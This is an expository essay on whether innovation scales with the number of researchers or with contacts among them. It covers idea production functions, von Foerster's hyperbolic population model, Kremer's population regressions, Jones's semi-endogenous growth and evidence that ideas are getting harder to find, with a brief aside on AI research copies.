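# Whether innovation scales with population or with interaction among innovators

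## What it means for ideas to come from people or from contact

Growth theory, a branch of economics, studies why output per person keeps rising over the long run. Most of its modern models attribute the rise to new ideas, meaning knowledge, such as a design, method or recipe, that lets people produce more from the same inputs. In some models, each researcher finds ideas at a certain rate, so progress depends on how many researchers there are. In others, ideas come from exchanges between researchers, so progress depends on how many exchanges take place.

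Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff from 10 researchers to 20, with the same equipment per person and newcomers as able as the existing staff. If everyone works alone at a steady rate, the laboratory's output of ideas doubles. If the researchers give one another ideas that none of them would have had alone, output may more than double. If they pursue the same leads, or spend too much time keeping up with each other's results, output less than doubles. The same outcomes are possible for a country's research, or the world's.

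### The idea production function

Unlike a factory or a worker, an idea can be used by one person and remain fully available to everyone else. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and Romer built a model of growth on it in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) illustrates it with a computer chip. A firm that wants to make twice as many chips needs a second factory and a second workforce, but it can reuse the design. Doubling the factories and workers therefore doubles output, and improving the design as well more than doubles it.

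However, the scientist who has learned a nonrival design is still rival, because, as Jones points out, she cannot work on two projects at once. Learning an idea also takes time, even when the idea is free.

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research labour and existing knowledge:

dA/dt = c · N^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount research adds to it per unit of time, N is the number of researchers, and c is a constant for how productive they are. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, divides both sides by A, so the left-hand side is the growth rate of technology: (dA/dt)/A = c · N^λ · A^(−β).

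The exponent λ alone determines how adding researchers immediately affects the rate of progress. If the number of researchers doubles while existing knowledge stays fixed, the rate rises by a factor of 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1, about 1.4 if λ is a half, and 4 if λ is 2.

The exponent β describes how each advance affects later research. With research labour fixed, a one per cent rise in the level of technology lowers its growth rate by β per cent. If β is zero, a team of constant size keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year. Between the two, old ideas help researchers add more each year, which economists call standing on shoulders, but not enough to keep the growth rate up. Above 1, even the absolute additions shrink, which Jones compares to anglers fishing out a pond. On Jones's reading of the data, estimates of β range from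 about 0.2 for the density of transistors on chips to about 3 for the American economy if λ is 1.

The ratio λ/β gives the long-run return to research. If technology grows at a steady rate g, then g = c · N^λ · A^(−β), so A = (c · N^λ / g)^(1/β), and one per cent more researchers goes with λ/β per cent more technology. Two fields can share this ratio and still respond very differently to new staff. With λ = 1 and β = 2, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate at once, but the gain fades quickly. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the growth rate rises by only 41 per cent, and the gain fades more slowly. In both fields technology ends up about 1.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been, so someone who sees only the long-run outcome cannot work out λ.

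### Counting heads and counting pairs

The view that ideas come from people assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are. Kremer (1993) makes this assumption for a whole population in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Doubling the population then doubles the number of inventions, so λ is 1. The economist Kuznets (1960) had made a similar argument about talent in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*. If 0.05 per cent of people are geniuses (a purely illustrative figure), a population of one million contains 500 and a population of two million contains 1,000, provided that the additional people get as good an education as the rest.

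Kuznets did not think that the matter ended there. He inclined strongly to the view that a larger group of researchers produces more per head as well as more in total, in part because greater numbers allow "more intensive intellectual contact". The simplest way to put numbers on this is to count pairs. Each of N people can pair up with N − 1 others, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so there are N(N−1)/2 pairs. Ten researchers make 45 pairs and 20 researchers make 190. If each pair produces ideas at a steady rate, the laboratory that doubled its staff has raised its output more than fourfold. For large groups the factor is almost exactly four, which corresponds to λ = 2. (Taken literally, the pair count also implies that a researcher on her own never has an idea, so it makes more sense as an account of what contact adds than as an account of all discovery.)

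But the pair count is only the number of exchanges that could take place. The number that do take place depends on the contacts per researcher, k, which is how many other researchers one researcher learns from in a given period. Total contacts are then N·k/2, where dividing by two again corrects for counting each contact from both ends. If everybody learns from everybody, k equals N − 1 and the formula gives the pair count.

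Suppose the ten researchers all talk to one another, so that k is 9 and there are 45 contacts. If the staff doubles to 20 but each person still has time for only nine colleagues, there are 90 contacts. The contact view then predicts a doubling of ideas, just as the head count does. When k is fixed, counting researchers and ideas cannot distinguish the two views. Their predictions differ only if k grows with the size of the group. If k grows as N^θ, contacts grow as N^(1+θ), so θ measures how far the contact view departs from the head count. The two views agree at θ = 0, and at θ = 1 contacts grow as fast as the number of possible pairs.

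Research on cities uses the same condition. *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* (2025) starts from a formula in which a city's output equals the output of one encounter, times N², times the chance that any two residents meet. If the average resident has k contacts, that chance is k/N, and output is proportional to N·k. This proportionality also depends on an encounter being worth as much in a large city as in a small one. If additional contacts mostly repeat what earlier ones have said, k can rise without much effect on ideas.

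### How far contacts grow with numbers

Measured values of θ are much closer to zero than to one. In *The scaling of human interactions with city size*, Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues (2012) used 15 months of Portuguese mobile phone records and found that a city's total contacts grow as N^1.12, so θ is about 0.12. They describe this as 12 per cent more contacts per person for every doubling of population, but 2^0.12 is 1.087, so the increase is nearer 9 per cent. *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* gives a θ of about 0.19 for Brazil's 100 largest cities, but that value is extrapolated from one operator's customers in 2013, when many Brazilians had several phone numbers. The Portuguese result may also depend on how a city is defined. *Wandering in cities* (2015) reports that under one European definition, which only nine cities meet, the contacts are compatible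 with a k that does not grow at all.

These phone calls are among residents of all kinds, and most have nothing to do with research. Burghardt, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions*, studied researchers specifically. They used almost ten million papers to track institutions in computer science, physics, mathematics and sociology, and counted the pairs of researchers who had written a paper together. As an institution grew, its number of co-author pairs grew on average as about the 1.2 power of its size, which again puts θ near 0.2. At that rate, a laboratory that doubled from 10 people to 20 would go from 45 contacts to about 103, well short of the 190 possible.

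As the institutions grew, their teams got larger, but papers per researcher stayed roughly constant. This seems to count against the contact view, because contacts grew faster than the number of researchers and papers did not. I would not give this much weight, since a paper is a poor unit for ideas and larger teams may write better papers. Burghardt and colleagues found that physics and sociology institutions whose collaborations grew faster tended to have somewhat more impact, but the correlations were weak (0.27 at most), and they found no significant ones in computer science or mathematics.

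### Duplication, and the time that learning takes

Duplication, in which researchers work separately to find the same thing at the same time, lowers λ. If a field has 100 equally promising leads and each researcher picks one at random, 10 researchers will cover an average of 9.6 different leads and 20 will cover 18.2. Doubling the number of researchers therefore raises the number of leads under study by 90 per cent. If the field has only 10 leads, the averages are 6.5 and 8.8, and the gain is 35 per cent. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to additional research inputs, which fits a λ below 1.

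Contact can reduce duplication. If the 20 researchers tell one another which of the 100 leads they have taken, they cover 20 different leads. So contact may matter a good deal even if no conversation produces an idea.

Learning what others have found also takes time. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) modelled a community of N researchers in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*. Each researcher acts once per unit of time on average. Anyone at the front of the field innovates and moves one step ahead, and anyone behind copies a researcher at the front. Everyone always knows how far everyone else has got, so nobody wastes effort rediscovering old results. Even under these ideal conditions, the front advances at only about √(2N/π) steps per unit of time, which amounts to a λ of one half.

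This is because after each advance only one researcher is at the front, and everyone else has to catch up before they can contribute. By the formula, 100 researchers make about 8 advances per unit of time and 400 make about 16, while the share of all actions that go into innovation falls from about 8 per cent to about 4.

Nunn and colleagues also worked out a version in which researchers do not know who is ahead and learn from a colleague picked at random. In this version, adding researchers soon stops helping. Their formula implies a ceiling of about 1.44 steps per unit of time for a community of any size, even if its members divide their time optimally between innovating and learning. A lone researcher who only innovates makes 1 step per unit of time.

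Both results depend on treating knowledge as a single ladder. In this model, a meeting only passes on what one of the two people already knew, and researchers cannot move into separate specialities where they would have less to catch up on. Kuznets's case for increasing returns relied on what the model leaves out. Still, the model shows that λ can be well below 1 even with unlimited access to other people's knowledge.

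When Kremer generalised his model, he used a single exponent on population, λ, to represent contact and specialisation, which may raise research output per head, and duplication, which may lower it. A measured λ of 1 could therefore mean that researchers neither help nor hinder one another, or that contact adds 0.2 to the exponent and duplication subtracts 0.2. A λ above 1 wouldn't prove that contact was the cause either. Kremer notes that in some growth models, market size alone produces more than proportional returns, since a larger population means more customers for each invention.

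### Joining ideas without meeting

Recombination means making a new idea by joining existing ones, and it is easy to confuse with contact. A chemist who reads a physics paper from thirty years ago and sees a use for it has recombined two ideas without meeting anybody. Nonrivalry makes this possible, because any number of readers can use the same paper. Kuznets distinguished recombination from contact in his argument for increasing returns. One of his reasons was that fields depend on one another, so progress in chemistry helps physics and progress in both helps physiology. The other was the dense intellectual atmosphere of large cities.

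The number of possible combinations depends on how many ideas exist, so it belongs with A in the equation, not N. Ten ideas make 45 pairs whether one person knows them or a thousand people do. Jones observes that twenty steps in the assembly of a chip can be ordered in about 10^18 ways. He also repeats a question attributed to the economist George Akerlof about how many such combinations are like chicken ice cream. Finding the few good ones takes research labour. If recombination drives progress, then more researchers help by searching faster, and they may do so without talking to each other.

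### Why it matters for AI copies

Jones raises the prospect that artificial intelligence could augment or even replace people as researchers. The natural way to represent this in the equation is to add AI copies, meaning running instances of an AI model that do research, to N. But a λ estimated from human research reflects how many colleagues a person can follow, how long she takes to read their work, and how often two people unknowingly choose the same project.

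AI copies may differ from people on each count. If the operator of a thousand copies can easily pass the findings of one to all the others, k could grow almost in step with N, which it does not do for people. If each copy has to use computing time to absorb the others' findings, something like the catching-up problem of Nunn and colleagues returns. Copies of the same model may also be more likely than people to pick the same leads, which would make duplication worse. The value of λ matters a lot here because the number of copies could rise so quickly. At a given level of technology, a thousandfold increase in research labour multiplies the rate of progress by about 32 if λ is one half, by 1,000 if λ is 1, and by a million if λ is 2, as under the full pair count.

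## 1960 to 1993: explaining the acceleration of population growth

By the estimates Kremer collected, the world's population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, by 0.07 per cent a year from then until 1600, and by 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Because the growth rate rose, the population took less and less time to double. Some researchers attribute this acceleration to communication among people, and others to the number of inventors. Below, N is the number of people in the world or in a region, not the number of researchers.

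### A coalition against nature

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that the growth rate of the human population may rise with its size, because people can communicate. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for the same food, so their growth rate falls as their number rises, and eventually the number levels off. Creatures that communicate poorly have to compete with one another, but people can form coalitions. If these coalitions keep merging, the whole species becomes a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be better at fending off dangers and improving living conditions, which would allow the population to grow faster.

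In symbols, (dN/dt)/N = h · N^m, where h is a constant and m is the percentage rise in the growth rate when population rises by one per cent. The coalition argument implies only that m is positive. To estimate m, von Foerster and colleagues gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another. The best fit was m = 1.01 ± 0.01, and the estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve.

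If m is exactly 1, the growth rate is proportional to N, and the number of people added each year is proportional to N²:

dN/dt = h · N²

Dividing both sides by N² gives d(1/N)/dt = −h, so 1/N falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero at a finite date, t₀, when N becomes infinite. The solution, N = 1/(h · (t₀ − t)), is a hyperbola, so demographers and physicists call this hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until t₀. If t₀ is 100 years away, the population doubles in 50 years and doubles again in the next 25.

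The fitted t₀ was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The decimal falls in mid-November, and von Foerster and his coauthors chose Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, using the formula and the population figures of their day. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. According to Time magazine, von Foerster did not really believe that this would happen. As a practical measure, the paper proposed holding world population constant by reducing family size to just over two children.

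The coalition argument does not explain why m should be 1. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza gave a more definite reason in his 1996 theory of population growth. There too, the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population, because people interact and exchange information across the whole species. This is the pair count from the laboratory example, applied to everyone alive.

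Taken literally, the interaction explanation requires each person's contacts to rise in proportion to world population (θ = 1). At a θ of 0.2, about the highest value measured for cities and research institutions, a tenfold rise in population would multiply the growth rate by about 1.6, not by 10. Those measurements compare modern places of different sizes, so they don't capture how ships, printing and the telegraph increased the number of people each person could learn from over the centuries. But then much of the extra contact would come from improving technology, not only from population growth.

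### The same curve from inventors working alone

Kuznets made his argument about talent in the same year as the *Doomsday* paper. The economist Julian Simon similarly argued, in books published in 1977 and 1981, that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Kremer combined this idea with Malthus's claim that the available technology limits population size in a model of population growth.

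In the model, people produce output from labour and a fixed amount of land. Output is A · N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population, and α is less than 1 because adding workers leaves less land for each. Output per person is therefore A · N^(α−1), which rises with technology and falls with population.

In the Malthusian part of the model, population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when income is below it. Income therefore returns to that level, and better technology eventually supports more people at the old standard of living. Setting output per person equal to a constant makes population, N, proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is the level of technology and 1 − α is land's share of output. Kremer takes a third as a generous estimate of that share, so a one per cent improvement in technology supports about three per cent more people.

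Next comes invention. The model counts heads, so λ is 1, and it also takes β to be 0, which makes technology grow at the rate (dA/dt)/A = c · N. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, its growth rate is

(dN/dt)/N = c · N / (1−α)

This is von Foerster's equation with m = 1, but the model doesn't assume that people form coalitions. An inventor who never speaks to another inventor contributes as much as anyone else. The acceleration comes from nonrivalry. One invention raises everybody's output, a larger population produces more inventions, and those inventions support a still larger population. Economists now call this explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising because technology increases the inputs that produce further technology.

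Contact still matters in the model, because an invention has to reach people before they can use it. Kremer allows this to take any length of time, so the prediction applies to the world and not to individual countries. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many. In Kremer's model contact only spreads ideas, whereas on Kuznets's view it also helps people to have them.

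Some of the most populous countries, such as China and India, had low research output in modern times, which seems to count against the model. Kremer replies that poverty may make people less productive as researchers. If a country's population rises while its technology stays the same, income falls. Total research then falls too if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Comparing countries at a single date could therefore show less invention in more populous countries. Over the long run, though, the Malthusian step holds income steady, so a growing world population would still produce more inventions.

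### Kremer's regressions and the quality of the data

If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, the growth rate of population would be unrelated to its level. Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, using figures mostly from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth (standard error 0.03). The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. Giving more weight to longer periods left the slope at about 0.50 but lowered the share of variation explained to 62 per cent.

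The early population figures are little more than informed guesses. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million people, while an older source, Deevey, gives 86.5 million. Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast, and so pairs small populations with high growth. He adds that prehistoric growth was so slow that even a large proportional error in its rate is tiny next to modern rates. When he repeated the regression with three other sets of estimates, including Deevey's, the slopes were between 0.50 and 0.82.

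Historians may also fill gaps in the record using a theory of their own, in which case the regression could simply reproduce that theory. McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed that population jumps after a great invention such as farming and then levels off. Filling gaps on that basis would have worked against Kremer's result, as would assuming steady percentage growth.

These replies deal fairly well with random error, but they do not explain some features of the figures. In Kremer's table, population grows from 50 million in 1000 BC to 150 million in 200 BC, or by about 0.14 per cent a year. It then grows from 170 million in AD 1 to 265 million in AD 1000, or by only about 0.04 per cent a year, although there were many more people. Some of his tests detect a break around 200 BC, and he suggests that the settlement of new land may have sped up earlier growth, or that the break is due to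 chance. He attributes later lapses to the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the wars of the seventeenth century.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted 1/N, where N is world population, against time from 10,000 BC to 2023. Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line on this plot. The data from about 1800 to 2000 form a nearly straight line that would reach zero in 2030 if extended, close to the 1960 forecast. But the data before about 1700 follow a different, much flatter curve that would have reached zero in 3130.

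His equation for the growth rate has a constant part and a part proportional to population. On the earlier curve, the constant part is about 0.036 per cent a year and was the larger of the two until about 1191, so most of the growth rate before then did not depend on population size. In his fitted values, an extra 100 million people was associated with about 0.009 percentage points more annual growth before 1700 and about 0.038 points more afterwards. Kremer's single line, with a slope of 0.052 points per 100 million, does not show this fourfold increase.

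This weakens the claim that one law held for all of history. Growth was far slower still before 10,000 BC, so the record also fits a few large steps in the growth rate, first with farming and then with industry. Yakovenko attributes the second step to fossil fuels. Kremer found a break in 1800 when he ended his data in 1960, but not when he used the full set. He thought people might have become more productive as inventors around 1800. Better contact between inventors could explain that, but so could better schooling or a run of inventions that made others easier.

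### What the exponent can and cannot determine

Even a perfect hyperbola would not settle whether people or contact drive invention. With the general idea production function, in which technology grows at the rate c · N^λ · A^(−β), the Malthusian step makes A proportional to N^(1−α). Substituting this for A gives a growth rate of population proportional to N^m, with

m = λ − β · (1−α)

The population record provides an estimate of m, which is not enough to determine both unknowns in the equation, λ and β. If land's share is a third and m is 1, then λ = 1 with β = 0 produces the same curve as λ = 2 with β = 3, which combines the full pair count with ideas that get harder to find very quickly. Kremer's estimates of m also range from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and the last year included.

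He did use the record to argue against a negative β. If λ were 0 and β were −3, m would still be 1, but population would have no effect on technology and each advance would make later ones easier. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so a β of −3 should have multiplied its growth rate by eight, which did not happen. Since β apparently cannot be negative, λ has to be about 1 or more, so additional people must have raised the rate of progress at least in proportion.

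This fits poorly with the evidence of diminishing returns in modern research, which puts λ below 1. But the two estimates measure different things. Over many centuries, a larger population can open up new occupations and fields, while adding researchers to an existing field in a given year mostly puts more people on the same problems.

To find both unknowns, Kremer brought in a second fact. In his model, when population grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast. He took modern growth to be 2 per cent a year for technology and 1 per cent for population, so λ/β is 2, which together with m = 1 gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. A λ of 1.2 would mean that contact, specialisation and larger markets together slightly outweigh duplication. But the result depends heavily on the modern figures. If β is three times λ, as in Jones's estimate for the American economy, the two terms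 in the formula for m cancel, and population growth would not have accelerated at all. (Jones counts researchers and not the whole population, so the comparison is only rough.)

The same equation also follows from explanations that don't involve inventors or conversations. Yakovenko derives it from two quantities that increase each other: population, and a broad measure of what civilisation has achieved, including knowledge and infrastructure. For the period after 1700, he uses the extra carbon dioxide in the atmosphere as this measure, because it rose linearly with population until 2000. Fossil fuels supported a larger population, which then extracted more fuel. He also cites work that applies the same pair of equations to financial bubbles, where the two quantities are an asset's price and the money invested in it.

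*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) starts from an equation for how glasses respond to a disturbance and derives von Foerster's formula as an approximation to it. The equation can describe 12,000 years of population history if its main parameter is free to change from one period to the next. Because the equation is so flexible, a good fit to the population curve is weak evidence for any particular account of why growth accelerated.

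### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test compares places instead of dates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges that had joined the continents. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another for more than eleven thousand years. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people. The model then predicts faster progress in the larger regions, and so more advanced technology and denser populations by 1500.

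| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (million) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions rank in the same order by technological development as by size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers, and then Tasmania, whose people lacked even the spear-thrower and the boomerang. On Flinders Island, which has an area of about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance that the four regions that remained inhabited would fall in this order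 would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

The model fits the densities less well. Kremer chose the rate of progress per person to make the model match the Old World. With that rate, the model predicts roughly the right density for Australia and Tasmania, but only about a sixth of the actual density for the Americas. The rate is also about six times the one his regressions imply. He suggests that part of the gap may come from underestimating the population of 10,000 BC, and part from treating sub-Saharan Africa and Eurasia as one connected region when contact across the Sahara was very limited.

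The comparison is good evidence against theories in which technology advances at the same pace everywhere regardless of population, although it covers only five regions and a larger landmass may also offer more plants and animals worth domesticating. It cannot separate the effect of population from the effect of contact, because the regions differed in both. Tasmania's few thousand inhabitants included few potential inventors, and each of them could learn only from the same few thousand people. A Tasmanian may have known as many people personally as a villager in France did, but traders and travellers linked the villager to much of a population of 400 million.

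Kremer adds the cases of Britain and Japan, whose isolation was never complete. The sea cut Britain off around 5500 BC, and it fell behind the continent until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Immigrants from the mainland also brought more advanced technology to Japan. These cases show that access to a larger population's inventions matters a great deal, which both the population and interaction explanations predict. Distinguishing between them would require either places with similar populations but different amounts of contact, or records of where individual innovations occurred.

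### The end of hyperbolic growth

The full version of Kremer's model predicts that population growth will stop accelerating. There is a limit to how fast people can have children, so as technology improves faster and faster, population falls behind it and income per person starts to rise. Once people are rich enough, they choose to have fewer children, partly because the time spent raising a child costs them more in lost wages and partly because they spend more on education. Population growth then slows because of rising income rather than hunger or crowding. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

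The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, a few years after the *Doomsday* paper. The slowdown was hard to see in the totals at first, and during the 1970s and 1980s the 1960 formula was more accurate than many professional forecasts, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts. Population had been somewhat ahead of the formula's curve, so it did not fall behind until about 1993. The gap then widened quickly. For mid-2023 the formula gives about 54 billion people, while the World Bank's figure is 8.06 billion.

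UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* reported that the predicted date passed without incident and that the global fertility rate was slightly less than half its 1960 level. Yakovenko organised a conference in Vienna to mark the date. The Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* page described it as a discussion of the sense and nonsense in such predictions.

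In Yakovenko's own forecast, population peaks instead of becoming infinite. He argues that hyperbolic growth has to break down once population grows appreciably within a single human lifetime, and he modifies the formula so that 1/N comes close to zero in 2030 and then rises again. In this fit, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*, which puts the current population at around 8.3 billion. That is already above Yakovenko's maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. His formula also doesn't include births or deaths, and it predicts a steep fall only because the curve after the peak has to mirror the curve before it.

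In Kremer's model, better technology leads to a larger population, but the demographic transition ended that relationship. Technology kept improving, but people took the gains as higher incomes instead of larger families. World population therefore stopped being a usable measure of technology, and economists studying what produces ideas had to count researchers and measure productivity directly.

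## 1990 to 2020: growth models with a count of researchers

In the growth models economists have built since 1990, ideas come from researchers paid by firms. N is the number of these researchers, and population is a separate quantity. Economists usually measure the level of technology, A, by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

### Romer's model and the twentieth-century record

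Romer (1990) set λ to 1 and β to 0, as Kremer later did for whole populations, so that (dA/dt)/A = c · N. Doubling the number of researchers then doubles the annual percentage growth of technology, however advanced technology already is.

*Growth without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) recounts that in some earlier models, researchers did not become more productive as the rest of the economy did, so workers moved from research into production and growth stopped. Romer avoided this problem by setting β to 0, which assumes that each advance raises the productivity of later researchers in full proportion. But the same assumption ties the growth rate to the number of researchers, so growth has to accelerate for as long as that number rises. Economists call this a scale effect.

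Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts Romer's equation. The number of scientists and engineers in research and development in the major OECD economies had risen several-fold over a few decades, while productivity growth had stayed constant or fallen. *Estimating Idea Production* reports that American research input grew by 5.15 per cent a year on average from 1948 to 2014, while total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent. At that pace, research input doubles about every 14 years. Under Romer's equation, productivity growth should have doubled just as often, and by 2014 it should have been more than twenty times as high as in 1948.

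Comparing countries is a weaker test. Young cites a 1992 study by Backus, Kehoe and Kehoe, who found that larger economies had faster growth in manufacturing but not in output as a whole. But Jones pointed out in 2021 that countries also grow through ideas from abroad, so their own headcounts are a poor measure of research input.

### Jones's long-run result

Jones kept Romer's framework but let β be positive. The growth rate of technology is then g = c · N^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the term N^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at βg. The growth rate itself therefore changes at the proportional rate

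(dg/dt)/g = λn − βg

When g is above λn/β, the right-hand side is negative and growth slows. When g is below that value, growth speeds up. Either way it settles at

g = λn/β

If λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year, technology ends up growing by 1 per cent a year. A single jump in the number of researchers leaves technology permanently higher, but growth speeds up only for a while before returning to its earlier rate. If the number of researchers stops rising, technology still improves, but by an ever smaller percentage each year. Growth that can last only if the number of researchers keeps rising is called semi-endogenous.

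Growth can take a very long time to adjust to its long-run rate, λn/β. Near that rate, the gap closes at about λn a year, so if λ is 1 and n is 1 per cent, half the gap remains after about 70 years. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones concluded that the American economy was far from its steady state, because education and the share of people in research had been rising for decades. In his 2021 accounts, population growth contributes only about 20 per cent of American growth since 1950. More education, a better allocation of resources and more intensive research account for the rest, and none of these can rise forever.

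Better researchers could in principle take the place of additional ones, but Jones doubts that they could do so indefinitely. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, for example, 20 years of education raises her productivity by a fixed amount. To keep growth going, each generation would have to learn more than the last in the same number of years, and Jones sees essentially no evidence that this happens.

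Young objected that Jones had removed the effect of scale on growth only by removing long-run growth itself. A larger market could revive growth in Jones's model only temporarily. Jones answers that population growth is a historical fact, and that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. His model therefore needs no special assumption to produce exponential growth in the number of researchers, at least while populations are growing.

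### Research spread over more products

Young explained the missing acceleration differently. He drew on the museum curator Seabury Gilfillan, who observed in 1935 that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways. Gilfillan had found 20 devices for guiding a piston rod in a 1901 book, and 18 methods of contraception in a more recent one. When a market grows, more of these parallel solutions become profitable, so firms bring them out, and each one needs its own researchers.

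If N researchers are divided evenly among V products, each product has N/V researchers. In a simple version of the argument, the quality of each product improves at a rate that depends only on N/V. If N and V both grow in proportion to population, N/V and the rate of improvement stay the same. For example, an economy with 1,000 researchers and 10 products has 100 researchers per product, and so does an economy twice the size, with 2,000 researchers and 20 products. People in the larger economy are better off because they have more products to choose from, but those products improve no faster. The additional researchers work on different products, so they neither help nor hinder the existing ones.

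Peretto, Howitt and others published models with the same mechanism in the late 1990s. Economists call them second-generation endogenous growth models. Like Romer's model and unlike Jones's, they allow technology to keep growing with a constant number of researchers.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. Laincz and Peretto found in 2006 that the number of American firms rises with population, and that the number of research workers per firm is roughly stable. Ji and Seater (2019) cite that study and four others as strong empirical support for these models. Population still matters in these models. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, cites a 1999 paper in which Jones showed that in them, too, a larger population has a higher income per person at any given date.

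### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The second-generation models can be tested within a single product line, where they predict that a constant number of researchers will produce constant percentage growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in industries, products and firms, as well as in the whole American economy. For each case, they divided the growth rate of some measure of technology by the effective number of researchers to get research productivity, which should stay constant if β is 0 and λ is 1.

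The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth of about 35 per cent a year held steady for decades, while the research effort of companies such as Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments rose by a factor of 18 from the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before. Research effort grew roughly a fifth as fast as chip density, so β is about 0.2 if λ is 1.

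Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers in the whole economy by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of highly educated men. Research input rose steeply while productivity growth was flat or falling, and they put β at about 3.1 if λ is 1. β measures the loss of growth for each one per cent rise in technology. It is about fifteen times as high for the economy as for chip-making, but chip density rises about 25 times as fast as total factor productivity, so research productivity fell at least as quickly per year for chips.

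The cases are not a random sample. Bloom and colleagues considered many others but kept only those for which they could match a measure of research to a measure of results. For example, they left out the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they could not add up the research behind them.

The measures of research input and productivity are also open to doubt. A college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, so graduates' earnings may be a poor guide to the price of research. In 2021 Guzey and colleagues argued that reasonable changes to the measure of research input alter the findings, especially for Moore's law. Total factor productivity is what remains after economists account for capital, labour and education, so it depends heavily on how they account for them. For China after 1978, *Estimating Idea Production*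 cites one estimate of 3.6 per cent annual productivity growth and another of about zero.

### The present state of the dispute

If research productivity falls within each product line, a constant number of researchers per product cannot sustain growth. In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) accept the evidence that productivity falls in this way but argue that new product lines make up for it. Camera makers eventually ran out of ways to improve film cameras, but the digital camera opened up new work on sensors and software. In their model, established firms improve their products until they run out of ideas, and new firms replace them with products that have more room for improvement.

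Whether lasting growth requires population growth depends on this replacement. Aghion and colleagues chose their model's parameters to match American growth of 2 per cent a year, with population growing by 1 per cent. If population growth falls to zero, growth in their model slows only to 1.78 per cent, whereas in Jones's model it eventually disappears. This result depends on the assumption that a new product starts at a quality proportional to the current average. If new products started at a fixed quality instead, the gains would vanish whenever old firms closed, and the model would become semi-endogenous too. To support their assumption, Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that newer American manufacturing plants are more productive than older ones were when they opened, but this would also be true in Jones's model, because new firms can use everybody's earlier ideas.

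A working paper, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), argues that if growth has failed to accelerate because research is spread too thinly, as the second-generation models imply, then concentrating researchers on fewer products would accelerate it. Under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in the level of consumption. This result is awkward for the models because it is hard to believe that an opportunity this large has gone unused.

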